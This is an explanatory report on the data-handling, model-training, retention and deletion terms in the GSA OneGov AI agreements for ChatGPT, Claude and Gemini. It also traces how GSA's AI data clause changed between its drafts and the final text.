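# Data handling and model training terms in the GSA OneGov AI agreements

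## The OneGov AI deals and the documents that govern data

The OneGov AI agreements let US government agencies buy ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and a few other AI products at well below the usual commercial price. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods, services and office space for the rest of the federal government, negotiated the first of them in August 2025, when an agency could buy a year's access for a dollar or less. Federal employees who use the products send drafts, case notes, code and questions to systems that private companies run. The terms of purchase therefore determine whether a company may train its models on that material (use it to change the models' parameters), how long and where the company may keep it, and who may read it. GSA's announcements contain very little about these terms. Most of the details are in other documents, which bind different parties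 and are only partly public.

### How an agency buys

Through its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates deals with software makers once on behalf of all agencies. In September 2026 GSA put the programme's savings at about $1.68 billion, and attributed roughly $1.4 billion of that to AI agreements that it said had widened access for some 3.5 million federal employees.

A OneGov deal fixes a price, but an agency still has to place an order. Agencies order mostly through the Multiple Award Schedule (the Schedule), GSA's standing catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, and the contract holder is often a reseller. GSA's *Buy SI* page (SI is "super intelligence", GSA's current name for AI) lists "Contact reseller" as the way to buy ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The agency gets a quote, issues an order under the reseller's contract with GSA and pays the reseller, which obtains the service from OpenAI, Anthropic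 or Google.

When the government buys through a reseller, its contract is with the reseller. The AI company is the reseller's supplier and owes the government whatever obligations the reseller's contract passes down, plus whatever the company promises in its own terms of service.

Under OpenAI's 2026 renewal, agencies can also buy directly or through cloud marketplaces. In 2025, GSA told legislative and judicial branch agencies to order Claude through their own contract vehicles. The purchasing route can affect data terms because a clause that GSA writes into its own contracts does not automatically appear in contracts made by Congress or the courts.

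### The three deals

On August 6, 2025, GSA announced that any participating federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's commercial service for organisations, for $1 for one year. Anthropic followed on August 12 with Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, also at $1 per agency for up to a year, and open to all three branches of government. On August 21, GSA added Google's Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency, an offer it described as "valid through 2026". None of the three announcements mentions training or how long the companies keep data. The nearest references are to security authorisations for Claude for Government and Google's cloud, and to "data privacy" in a list of Google's security features.

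Anthropic's deal then ran into a dispute over the permitted uses of Claude. According to the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the Department of Defense had demanded the use of Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic had asked to exclude certain uses even where they were lawful. In early 2026 the department designated the company a "supply chain risk", and the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology within six months.

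The order apparently did not end the OneGov offer. In September, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026) reported an extension at the old price to the end of October. GSA's original price was $1 per agency, but trade press reports of the extension give it as $1 per user, a large enough difference that an agency relying on the extension should check its order. Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon continued in late October, though *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) judged that its relations with officials elsewhere in the government were solid.

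By then GSA had begun to replace the nominal prices of 2025 with discounts on usage. The OpenAI renewal, which GSA announced on September 10, 2026, takes 50% off the price of tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure use. It runs for 27 months, from October 1, 2026 to the end of December 2028, with no platform fee or minimum order. Anthropic's new deal, announced on October 27, takes 40% off and lasts until January 2029. State, local, territorial and tribal governments can use both deals.

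Google does not have a new OneGov deal yet. The $0.47 price for Gemini was due to expire in September, but GSA extended it to November 15. On November 17, GSA's website showed a new end date of February 28, 2027, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). Google declined to comment. Only federal agencies are eligible for the deal.

### Six kinds of document

Somebody who wants to know what OpenAI may do with a federal employee's prompt has at least six kinds of paper to consider.

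| Document | Whom it binds | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
| GSA's press release | Nobody | Yes |
| The AI company's commercial terms | The company and its customer, unless the federal contract overrides them | The standard versions, yes; negotiated versions, usually not |
| The reseller's Schedule contract, with the agency's order | The reseller and the government | The Schedule's standard clauses, yes; the signed papers for these deals, apparently not |
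| OMB memorandum M-25-22 | Federal agencies | Yes |
| FedRAMP authorisation | The provider of the cloud service, as a condition of government use | The list of authorised services, yes; the detailed security files, no |
| GSA's AI data clause | The contractor whose contract contains it, and subcontractors that handle government data | Yes |

The signed contract ranks highest in practice but is the hardest to obtain. GSA's page for buyers lists the price, end date, eligibility and how to order, but doesn't include the contract text. No copy of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google agreement appears to be public, either posted by GSA or released on request. Outsiders therefore know about the data terms of these deals only from announcements, or from general rules that ought to apply to them.

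The companies' commercial terms are easier to find. Federal procurement rules call them "commercial supplier agreements," which *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) defines as terms that vendors customarily offer to the public and intend as legally binding on the end user. The definition covers terms in any format, whether they appear on an employee's screen at registration or on paper attached to a quotation. A vendor's promise in such terms not to train on business customers' data is a real promise, but vendors write their own standard terms and revise them.

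M-25-22 is an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, on how agencies should buy AI. Its instructions include putting a restriction on training with government data in contracts. The instructions are addressed to agencies, so if an agency leaves the restriction out, the agency, not the vendor, has failed to follow the memorandum.

FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use at set security levels, covers how well a provider protects a system. The contract determines whether the provider may use the data in that system. GSA tells buyers that cloud providers must have an authorisation "or [be] in the process of obtaining" one, a looser test than many readers of the announcements would assume.

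### GSA's AI data clause

GSA wrote its clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, to put data terms in the contract itself, with the same wording for every vendor. The GSAR is GSA's supplement to the general federal procurement rules.

The first draft appeared on March 6, 2026, about a week after the break with Anthropic, and the dispute influenced its terms. According to Burr & Forman, the draft would have required contractors to license their AI systems to the government for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing tasks because of the vendor's discretionary policies. It applied to every Schedule contractor that provided AI or used it in performing a contract. It also made contractors responsible for AI companies with which they had no subcontract. GSA had planned to add it to the Schedule within weeks, in an update called Refresh 31.

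Industry objected, and GSA held the clause back. On June 17 it published a second draft with a narrower title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems (LLMs)" (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The new draft dropped the sweeping licence and added protection for material contractors owned beforehand, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

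GSA posted the final text on September 28 as a class deviation, an agency's authorised departure from its published procurement rules. The clause is policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule, a process that will bring another round of public comment (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). So it binds GSA's contracting staff now but is easier to change than a regulation.

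The final clause covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into it or comes out of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all qualify. The clause no longer covers a contractor's purely internal use of AI. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (October 2026), the new definition of a subcontractor is any supplier or vendor that furnishes goods or services in connection with the contract and processes, transmits or handles Government Data. Government Data is the clause's term for the inputs and outputs it protects. Under that definition, an AI company that sells through a reseller is a subcontractor. The reseller must pass the clause down to it and be able to show compliance through documents such as the subcontractor's attestations.

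Where the clause applies, it takes precedence over any conflicting contractor policy, terms of service or click-through agreement, including terms that allow a use of data the clause forbids. The March draft had the same rule. It may be the most useful part of the clause for an agency, since most AI companies offer their standard terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. The vendor's terms still govern anything the clause does not address.

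### When the clause enters a contract

The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, but it did not enter every contract that day. Koses's general rules for these deviations require GSA contracting officers to use new language in solicitations issued on or after the effective date, and allow them to use it earlier. Officers may also add it to existing contracts "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the contractor must get something in return for accepting the change.

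Schedule contracts run for years, so nearly all of them count as existing contracts. GSA updates them in bulk by issuing a "refresh" of the Schedule's standard terms and sending each contractor a mass modification. The new clause becomes part of a contract once the contractor accepts the modification. The consultancy Federal Schedules' *GSA Compliance Alert* describes this process for an earlier refresh.

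GSA intended to include the AI clause in Refresh 34, planned for November 6. Press coverage since then has not confirmed that GSA kept to that date. Ramsden and Loring (2026), lawyers who wrote about the June draft, expected contractors to have 60 days to accept, so even a refresh issued on time would give them until early January 2027. A reseller could therefore be selling ChatGPT or Claude to agencies in December 2026 under a contract that does not yet contain the clause.

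Of the three deals, GSA has claimed data terms only for the OpenAI renewal. In its September 10 announcement, GSA described the agreement as "incorporating GSA's AI terms and conditions to help safeguard government data". The phrase almost certainly refers to this clause. GSA called the March draft its *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, and a policy analyst quoted in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) calls the finished clause "GSA's final AI terms and conditions".

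But on September 10 only the two drafts were public. GSA posted the final version on September 28, three days before the discount began. The agreement might contain the June draft, wording that GSA and OpenAI negotiated, or a commitment to adopt the clause once it was ready. The announcement doesn't specify which, and the versions differ in important ways. For example, the duty to pass terms down depended on a company's role in providing the AI in the June draft, but depends on whether the company handles government data in the final text. The final text also defines Government Usage Context as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing.

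Anthropic's deal has the better timing for the clause to apply, since GSA announced it eight days after the clause took effect. If GSA made a new contract for the deal from a solicitation issued after October 19, that contract must include the clause. If GSA instead added the 40% discount to Schedule contracts that resellers already held, as it ordinarily would for a price change, the rule for existing contracts applies, and the clause is added with the refresh or at the officer's discretion. Wilkinson's report of the deal covers pricing but not data terms.

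Less information is available about Google's offer, which keeps the 2025 price with a later end date. The 2025 agreement predates every draft of the clause. Unless a contracting officer added the clause when extending the offer, Gemini for Government orders will get it through the refresh, once a reseller accepts it. Until then, the orders depend on Google's own terms and whatever terms the ordering agency included.

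An agency can settle the question for its own purchase more easily than an outsider can. Its contracting officer can look for clause 552.239-7001 in the reseller's contract and, if it is there, identify the version by the date in its title (the March draft bore "Feb 2026").

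## Whether vendors may train on government data

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise not to train models on business customers' data by default. These promises are ordinary commercial policy and cover little besides training. A company can also learn a lot from the records associated with a conversation, such as logs, feedback and usage statistics. One of several disputes over the drafts of GSA's clause was how far it should protect those records.

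### The vendors' assurances

OpenAI published *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) on the day GSA announced the $1 offer. In it, the company wrote that ChatGPT Enterprise "does not use business data, including inputs or outputs, to train or improve" its models, and that "the same safeguards will apply to federal use". OpenAI described this as the product's existing practice, so agencies got the commercial policy rather than a special federal version.

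GSA's releases on Claude and Gemini don't mention training, so an agency buying either product has to look at the company's own terms. In 2025, when the companies made their offers, Anthropic's standard commercial terms barred it from training models on customer content. However, Anthropic has told commercial customers that it may train on material they deliberately send it, for example through a feedback button. Google's cloud terms at the time barred it from using customer data to train or fine-tune models without the customer's prior permission or instruction.

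A vendor can change its standard public terms whenever it likes, but a promise not to train on government data is harder to drop once it is part of a federal contract. GSA's standard contract language has for years let a vendor revise its commercial terms alone only if the revision is not material, and has required both sides to sign a modification if the revision changes the government's rights. Permission to train on agency data would be hard to describe as immaterial. This protection depends on the promise being in the contract, since a statement in a company's announcement is much weaker. The signed OneGov agreements are not public, so readers cannot check whether they include the promise.

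Even a binding promise not to train on government data would leave many other practices unrestricted. In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) argued that "we don't train on your data" may rule out only one use of inputs and outputs, and that the vendor could still keep, analyse and combine the records of how people use the tool. She wrote that a typical commercial AI agreement allows this and lets the provider put what it learns into the product it sells to other customers.

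### OMB's rule on training

M-25-22, the OMB memorandum on buying AI, addresses training more directly than the vendors' announcements do. It instructs agencies to write contracts that permanently prohibit using non-public agency inputs and the resulting outputs to further train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

The rule doesn't cover material the agency has already published or a model that a vendor trains for the agency alone. With the agency's explicit consent, a vendor could also use the agency's non-public documents to improve a product it sells to everyone. Because the rule is about training, it doesn't stop a vendor from studying an agency's usage to decide what to build or sell next.

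The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after October 1, 2025, and to renewals and extensions from that date. The first OneGov offers came in August 2025, so it may not cover some early orders, but the start date does not exempt the 2026 deals.

### The clause's definitions and prohibited uses

GSA's clause is broader than either the promises or the memorandum because it restricts the use of government data in general, with training as one example. The March version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined inputs as everything submitted to the system by or for the government, including prompts, instructions, source documents and knowledge bases. Outputs included the system's answers, logs, metadata, and anonymised, derivative and synthetic data, so a vendor could not have removed the names from a memo and treated the rest as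 its own.

The government owned all of this Government Data. The vendor received a licence to use it for the length of the contract, and only to perform the contract, to provide technical support under it, or to do something else that the contracting officer had authorised in writing. The draft then gave examples of prohibited uses:

- training, fine-tuning or otherwise improving any AI model, including one that a third party operates
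- informing the vendor's advertising, sales, strategy or other business decisions, or targeting anyone
- keeping, accessing or using the data beyond what the contract permits

These were only examples. The licence already prohibited all uses outside the permitted purposes, whether or not they were listed. However, the contracting officer could authorise other uses, and the parties to an individual order could agree to revise the whole paragraph on data rights. M-25-22's requirement of explicit consent would still apply to an agency that did so.

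The June draft kept this structure. Tillipman described the same permitted purposes, with separate prohibitions on model improvement and certain business uses. GSA changed the treatment of operational records and the vendor's own material more than it changed the rule on training.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on Government Data | Prohibited | Prohibited | No reported change |
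| System records outside the definition of outputs | Technical data with no "government data or government usage context" | Technical data with no "government information" or "government usage context" | "Technical system-level generated information" |
| Government Usage Context | No definition | No definition | A definition covering single records and records in aggregate |
| Vendor's own material | Vendor keeps the AI system and base models | Express protection for Background Data, the vendor's pre-existing material | A broader definition of Background Data |

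Will's coverage of the final text for the trade publication FedScoop described many changes but none to the training ban, so the ban very probably survives. GSA said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison, so a contracting officer who learned the rules from a summary of the June draft needs to read the final clause to check the exact wording.

Two definitions in the final clause affect what a vendor may do with records of use. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the definition of outputs now excludes technical system-level information, the vendor's underlying Background Data and third parties' proprietary data. Records that exist because of government use count as Government Usage Context even if, alone or together, they only reasonably support "a material inference" about the government's nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods.

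In both drafts, usage context limited the exclusion for technical data, so a log that revealed government use did not count as merely technical. The new definition would have little purpose unless it also limited the exclusion in the final clause, and the example below assumes that it does.

### An example: a procurement memo

Suppose an official pastes an unpublished memo into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The memo sets out the agency's plan to replace its cybersecurity supplier next year. The official finds the summary poor and clicks the thumbs-down button. The reseller's contract contains the final clause.

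The memo is an input, so OpenAI's assurance and the standard terms of Anthropic and Google cover it, but only against training and model improvement. Under the clause, the memo is Government Data. If the final text keeps the limits in the drafts, the vendor also can't pass it to its sales team, which might otherwise use the news that the agency is about to change suppliers.

The summary is an output and gets nearly the same treatment. But if the memo quotes the current supplier's confidential prices and the summary repeats them, the prices may have less protection in the summary than in the memo. This is because the final definition of outputs, which determines what the clause protects, excludes third parties' proprietary data. GSA presumably wanted to avoid a claim that the government owns a supplier's prices because a chatbot repeated them. The supplier's own confidentiality rights would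 not change.

A thumbs-down can send the vendor the whole conversation, and a vendor that treats feedback as voluntary may consider itself free to train on that conversation. Under the March draft, the government owned all feedback, and a vendor could not use feedback containing Government Data and confidential government information to improve its system. Will's account of the final text doesn't mention feedback. Even if GSA dropped that paragraph, the memo and the summary are still an input and an output when sent with feedback. Under the drafts, only a contracting officer could authorise another use, so an official could not consent by pressing a button. Whether a vendor may train on the rating alone is less clear, because it contains nothing from the memo and, without the attached conversation, probably reveals nothing about the agency.

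A token count for the exchange is a standard example of technical data. The no-training promises probably don't cover it because it is neither an input nor an output, and on its own it also falls outside the clause. A year of token counts for one office could be different, because a sharp rise each time the agency prepares an enforcement action would support an inference about its nonpublic workload.

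The no-training assurances and the final clause differ most in how they treat the pattern of an agency's queries. If forty officials asked about cybersecurity contracts, transition costs and termination rights in the current agreement over a month, a vendor could infer, without training on any prompt or even keeping the text, that the agency plans to switch suppliers. The no-training assurances don't prevent this. The final clause should, because the query records exist only through government use and together support an inference about the agency's priorities. How well it works depends on who decides whether the inference is "material".

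### Monitoring, analytics and fine-tuning

AI companies scan conversations for misuse, such as attempts to write malware. Scanning is not training, so the assurances don't prohibit it. The clause would probably also allow it insofar as it is part of running the service. Will reported that the final text lets providers of security, maintenance and similar services access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract.

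A vendor might want to use a flagged prompt to train a better misuse detector for all its customers. OpenAI's promise covers "OpenAI models", which arguably includes a detector. The March draft was clearer because it prohibited improving "other machine learning or AI models" as well as language models. A vendor can reasonably argue on safety grounds for learning from attacks on its systems, but under the licence in both drafts it would need written authorisation to use government data that way.

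The vendors' promises offer weaker protection against product analytics, because a company that counts how often users abandon a task and then redesigns a menu has improved its product without improving a model. If the count reveals government use, the drafts of the clause would bar the vendor from using it in its own business decisions. Otherwise, the count is technical data and the vendor can use it.

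Fine-tuning for the agency itself should be allowed, since the agency has asked for it. Google's terms allow training on the customer's instruction, and M-25-22 restricts only the training of publicly or commercially available models. The March draft prohibited training and fine-tuning, with no exception for work the agency had ordered. But its licence allowed the vendor to perform the contract, and a separate section provided for custom models, so the ban very likely did not apply to them.

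Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* notes that, under that draft, the government owned any model fine-tuned on government data. The vendor could not use the model for anyone else without written permission. The later versions gave vendors more protection for their intellectual property, so an agency that pays for fine-tuning should specify in its order who owns the result and whether the vendor may reuse any of it.

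### The dispute over usage records

Logs and metadata are a small part of the clause, but they matter commercially because vendors use them to find faults, plan capacity and decide which features to build. At GSA's listening session on July 14, commenters asked the agency to exclude them from the protected data, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), wanted data to count as processed by a model only if somebody sent it directly to the model. Many of the records a service creates around a conversation would then fall outside the clause.

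Another trade group, the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), asked GSA to preserve standard commercial terms. The Professional Services Council (2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed the June draft's narrower licence and protection of contractors' intellectual property, but asked GSA to narrow the data ownership provisions further. Industry complaints also covered topics other than logs. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had major issues with the possible exclusion of open-source AI and with the "unbiased AI principles", GSA's rules on political neutrality in a model's answers.

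Tillipman wanted to protect some logs but not all of them. She agreed that vendors need ordinary operational data to run a service, and that restrictions unique to the government cost money because vendors may need separate systems and new commitments from suppliers. But she thought the June exclusion didn't work. The draft listed performance metrics, token counts and processing times as examples of technical data, but excluded them only if they carried no usage context, a phrase it didn't define. The same kind of record could therefore be either protected or excluded, and the vendor would decide which inside its own systems, before the government knew there was a question.

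She proposed three questions about each record or pattern:

1. Does it exist in this form because the government used the system under the contract?
2. Does it reveal how the government works, as well as how the system performed?
3. If no single record does so, do the records together reasonably support a material inference about nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods?

For a planned stream of data, the contractor would ask the third question in advance, by considering what the stream could reveal at the level of detail collected. Tillipman compared this to USAi, GSA's own AI service for agencies, which separates types of system data and sets rules for each beforehand. USAi's approach is some evidence that vendors could apply the test, though it is easier for GSA to do this on its own platform than for a company serving thousands of customers.

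The final definition of Government Usage Context follows her questions closely, down to the phrase "material inference". She told Will that she was "obviously thrilled" with the added clarity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the final terms "a significant improvement" on the drafts and a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a group of technology companies, acknowledged many improvements but said that several areas could still discourage companies from selling to the government.

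The definition leaves some of Tillipman's questions open. She asked whether usage context should refer to one agency or to the whole government, since a record that reveals little about the government may reveal a lot about a small office. She also asked how significant an inference must be. The definition uses the word "material" but doesn't say how significant that is. A vendor could reasonably decide that a rise in one agency's queries is immaterial, while the agency, knowing what it was working on, would disagree.

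Her hardest case concerned general lessons. A contract might require a vendor to study where government users give up on a task and to fix the problem for that agency. Using the abandonment data to improve the commercial product would breach the June draft. But the vendor's engineers may also learn a broader design principle that contains no government information and that other customers' experience supports. The June draft did not specify whether applying that principle to the commercial product would still count as using government data.

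Tillipman suggested borrowing from the federal conflict-of-interest rules, under which agencies consider whether a firm gained access to useful nonpublic information and what it did to contain the advantage. If the same staff or systems handled both government data and general product development, that overlap could support an inference that the vendor used the data improperly. The vendor could rebut it with dated product plans or evidence of separate teams. This seems more workable than policing what engineers remember, although every vendor would have to keep records for disputes that may be rare.

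GSA has responded publicly in general terms. A spokesperson told Will that the agency had worked to "clarify definitions and contractor obligations, and improve commercial workability". Will's account of the final clause mentions no rule on general lessons. Tillipman said after the clause's release that there was "still a lot of work to do in this area".

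## How long data is kept, where it is stored and who may see it

A vendor that never trains on an agency's memo could still keep the memo for years, store it abroad, let its staff or suppliers read it, or hand it to a court. GSA's August 2025 announcements set no terms on any of these points, so most of the answers have to come from the vendors' standard terms and GSA's clause.

### Questions for GSA

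When GSA announced the first deal, the technology news site TechCrunch asked how the government would safeguard agencies' data and whether it would use private cloud systems (computers reserved for one customer) or on-premises systems (computers in the agency's own buildings). A GSA spokesperson said the government was taking a cautious, security-first approach and would protect sensitive information, according to TechCrunch's article *OpenAI is practically giving ChatGPT to the government for free*.

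That reply left out private cloud and on-premises systems, and it gave no retention period, storage location or limit on who could read the data. ChatGPT Enterprise is a shared service that OpenAI runs in cloud data centres, so an agency would get neither by default.

Others raised related concerns, though few were about OneGov itself. In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported that agencies had trouble fitting generative AI into existing federal policies, including those on data privacy. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* objects more generally that outsiders can't see how AI systems bought by governments store and process data. According to Will, four American civil liberties groups wrote jointly to GSA about the clause in 2026, and one of their main concerns was its rules on political neutrality.

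GSA now advises agencies to ask much the same questions that TechCrunch asked. Its *Buy SI* page, updated on November 25, 2026, recommends that they find out what data they can share with a tool, how the vendor protects that data and where it is stored. It also suggests starting with a small group of users and involving the agency's privacy and security chiefs.

It makes sense to leave some of these decisions to agencies, because a tax office and a weather office hold very different data and each can configure the same product differently. But GSA was negotiating for the whole government, and a small agency that dislikes the storage terms has much less power than GSA to change them.

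### The vendors' standard terms

The three companies published the terms below for business customers in late 2025. An agency can use them as a starting point when reading its own contract.

| | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Enterprise | Google Cloud, which hosts Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention while the account is open | Administrators choose the period | Until someone deletes the conversation, or for a period that administrators set (at least 30 days) | The customer controls deletion |
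| Time the vendor has to remove deleted data | 30 days | 30 days | Up to 180 days |
| Storage location | Choice of region for eligible customers | United States | Choice of region for many services |

These retention periods have exceptions. Anthropic could keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flagged it as a breach of the company's usage policy, and could keep the resulting safety scores for up to seven years. An official working on cyber defence might trigger such a flag with a legitimate question about malware.

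A court can also override a promise to delete data. In May 2025, the court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. As a result, OpenAI kept chats that millions of people with no part in the lawsuit had deleted. OpenAI said the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, and the obligation to keep new data ended that September, but a future order could be broader.

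A promise about where data is stored does not by itself cover where it is processed. Anthropic's terms, for example, allowed it to store a conversation in one country and process it in another. An agency that wants its data to stay in the United States throughout has to ask about processing, backups and remote access by support staff as well as storage.

The companies' terms limited their staff's access to purposes such as customer support, investigating misuse and complying with the law. The terms treated customer content as confidential but allowed disclosure in response to a valid legal demand, generally with notice to the customer if the law permitted it. The agency's administrators may see more than anyone at the vendor, since ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise both offer tools for exporting employees' conversations for compliance.

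### The clause's rules for handling data

GSA's March draft set detailed handling rules that would apply unless the ordering agency expressly stated otherwise. The draft shows what GSA wanted, but it is not in force. Published accounts of the final text confirm several of these rules, but an agency should check the others against the clause in its own contract.

The draft required general safeguards against loss, corruption and unauthorised access. Under what it called "eyes off" handling, nobody at the contractor or the AI company could review Government Data unless this was strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The company had to log and justify each review, keep it to the minimum, and let the government see the log. The June draft kept the eyes-off rule, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and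 Delmare, 2026).

The "only to the extent necessary" limit in the final clause applies to the many firms that help run a cloud service. Will reported that it covers cloud hosts and technical support, security and maintenance firms. For example, a support engineer could open a conversation to find out why it failed to load, but could not browse an agency's other conversations.

The final text also gives the government some means of checking. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the contractor must supply a summary of certain system activity, including access by human reviewers, through a documented interface with an administrative audit trail. This duty applies only to the extent that the system performs and records those functions. If a required capability doesn't exist when the government awards the contract, the contractor may develop it on a best-effort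 basis and offer an interim method. An agency could therefore go some time without a full log of who has read its data.

The March draft required contractors to segregate Government Data "logically" from other customers' data and not to mix the two. Logical separation means that software, access controls and encryption keep customers' data apart on equipment they may share. The draft also required continuous monitoring for unauthorised access. Even this version of the clause, GSA's strictest, would not have required a private cloud, which TechCrunch had asked about.

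The draft barred companies from moving, storing or accessing Government Data outside "the agreed-upon premises or authorized services" without the ordering agency's express written consent. Because the rule covered access as well as storage, an engineer who opened a file from an unapproved location would have broken it even if the file never left its server. The rule did not name a country, so its protection depended on what the agency had agreed to. An agency that accepted a vendor's worldwide service without specifying a region would have gained little from it.

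The March draft set no number of days for retention during the contract. It prohibited keeping data beyond the scope and duration that the contract permitted, so the period depended on the contract and the administrators' settings. The draft required safeguards against unlawful disclosure, but it had no procedure for legal demands, such as a subpoena for an agency's conversations, and did not require the vendor to warn the agency before complying. An agency that wants these protections needs to add a term to its order or rely on the vendor's own policy.

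### Deletion at the end of the contract

When a contract ends, the final clause requires the contractor to securely and permanently delete government data and anything it custom-built for the government. Zava notes that this expressly includes fine-tuned model weights, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and make it searchable), indexes and caches. The contractor must also delete copies, backups and derivatives, and document the deletion in writing. The government can give different instructions in writing.

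The detail is useful because a chatbot stores material in more than one place. If an employee uploads a 200-page file and the vendor later erases only the file, the searchable index made from it might still contain most of the text. The March draft included a similar duty but did not name embeddings, indexes or caches.

The deletion duty conflicts with some of the vendors' standard terms. Since the clause takes precedence over a conflicting policy, a vendor could not rely on its two-year period for flagged conversations to keep Government Data after the contract ends. It is less clear whether Google could use its 180-day period, because the March draft required deletion "upon" the end of the contract but gave no deadline for finishing. A vendor could argue that clearing old backups takes months. An agency can avoid this argument by setting a deletion deadline in the order.

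### Notice of violations

Under the final clause, the contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The March draft instead required notice within 72 hours of discovering any confirmed or suspected security incident, followed by daily updates until the contractor had resolved it. The notice had to describe the data affected, the steps taken and the measures to prevent a repeat. Contractors also had to preserve logs and other evidence for at least 90 days. The June draft kept the 72-hour notice and daily updates for incidents, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

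A violation of the clause and a security incident are often different things. If a hacker stole conversations from a company that had taken every reasonable precaution, that would be an incident but perhaps not a violation. A vendor's product team that studied an agency's prompts to plan next year's sales would violate the limits on use, but security software might never detect it. The final rule covers this kind of misuse, which matters for confidentiality. FedRAMP has its own procedures for reporting security incidents, and the March draft gave them priority in any conflict.

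The word "material" is the weak point, because the contractor first judges whether a violation is serious enough to report, and the government may not know that a violation occurred.

### How the duties reach subcontractors

A reseller may never see a prompt, so the handling rules matter only if they apply to the companies that do. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause applies them to a subcontractor only if it handles Government Data and its work involves designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the model that processes the data.

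In a sale of ChatGPT, this would cover OpenAI and very probably the cloud company that hosts the service. It would also cover an outside firm OpenAI hired to investigate flagged conversations, if the firm read an agency's prompts. It would not cover a company that only processes the reseller's invoices.

Letson and colleagues pointed out that the June draft's role-based duties would apply to developers and others throughout the supply chain who might not be party to the main contract. This was a particular problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for others to download and run. Such a developer may have no contract with the company running its model and may not know that a federal agency is using it. The developer can't delete conversations it never received or report who read them. PSC, a contractors' group, called the duties passed down to these developers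 unworkable.

Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, had an interest in the question. Will reported that Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer, wrote to GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This rule is better for confidentiality, because only the company that holds the conversations can protect or erase them. It works poorly for concerns about the model itself, such as who built it and whether a foreign government controls the builder. GSA kept separate requirements for foreign control. Contractors don't have to pass those requirements down for fully open models or open-source components, but this exception doesn't cover models for which only the weights are published.

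The reseller stays responsible for implementing the clause after passing it down. It must use "best efforts" to vet and oversee its AI subcontractors, which is a demanding standard but does not require it to guarantee the result. In practice, a small reseller has little power over OpenAI or Google, so it will depend heavily on the terms they are willing to sign.

### What an agency can verify

A contractor can show compliance through the terms it has passed down, attestations from its subcontractors and records of its own checks. An attestation is a signed statement that a company is following the rules. If the statement is false, the government has someone to hold responsible, but an attestation doesn't let anyone inspect the vendor's systems. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the June draft similarly allowed a contractor to meet its duty of due diligence by passing the clause down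 or obtaining attestations.

An agency's administrators can check the retention setting and storage region themselves, and can delete a test conversation to see whether it disappears from the export tool. They can also ask the reseller for the attestations and the names of the firms that handle the data. Zava, writing for private buyers, recommends asking for the format of the deletion record before signing, to make sure it covers indexes and caches as well as uploaded files. It also recommends pulling one activity summary during the pilot to find out what is missing. Federal agencies could do both fairly easily.

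Where compliance depends on how an agency sets up the product, the final clause requires the contractor to supply guidance, documentation and the technical means to comply. This partly addresses the complaint that GSA's buying guidance leaves agencies on their own.

Other claims are nearly impossible to check from outside. An agency can't see whether a copy survives in a backup, or whether a vendor employee read a conversation through a route the system doesn't log. The government's right to run its own tests on the live product doesn't help much, since those tests measure how the model answers. The March draft gave the government no right to inspect a vendor's data centres. It did require documents "sufficient to demonstrate compliance", but only ones the company already had. Independent auditors could check some of these claims, but an audit covers a sample of controls over a set period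 and can't prove that a particular conversation is gone.

### An order to stop using a vendor

The 2026 order gave agencies up to six months to stop using Anthropic's technology, and no agency appears to have published an account of what it did with its stored conversations. A future order could take effect immediately, when an agency has a year of its employees' chats on the vendor's servers.

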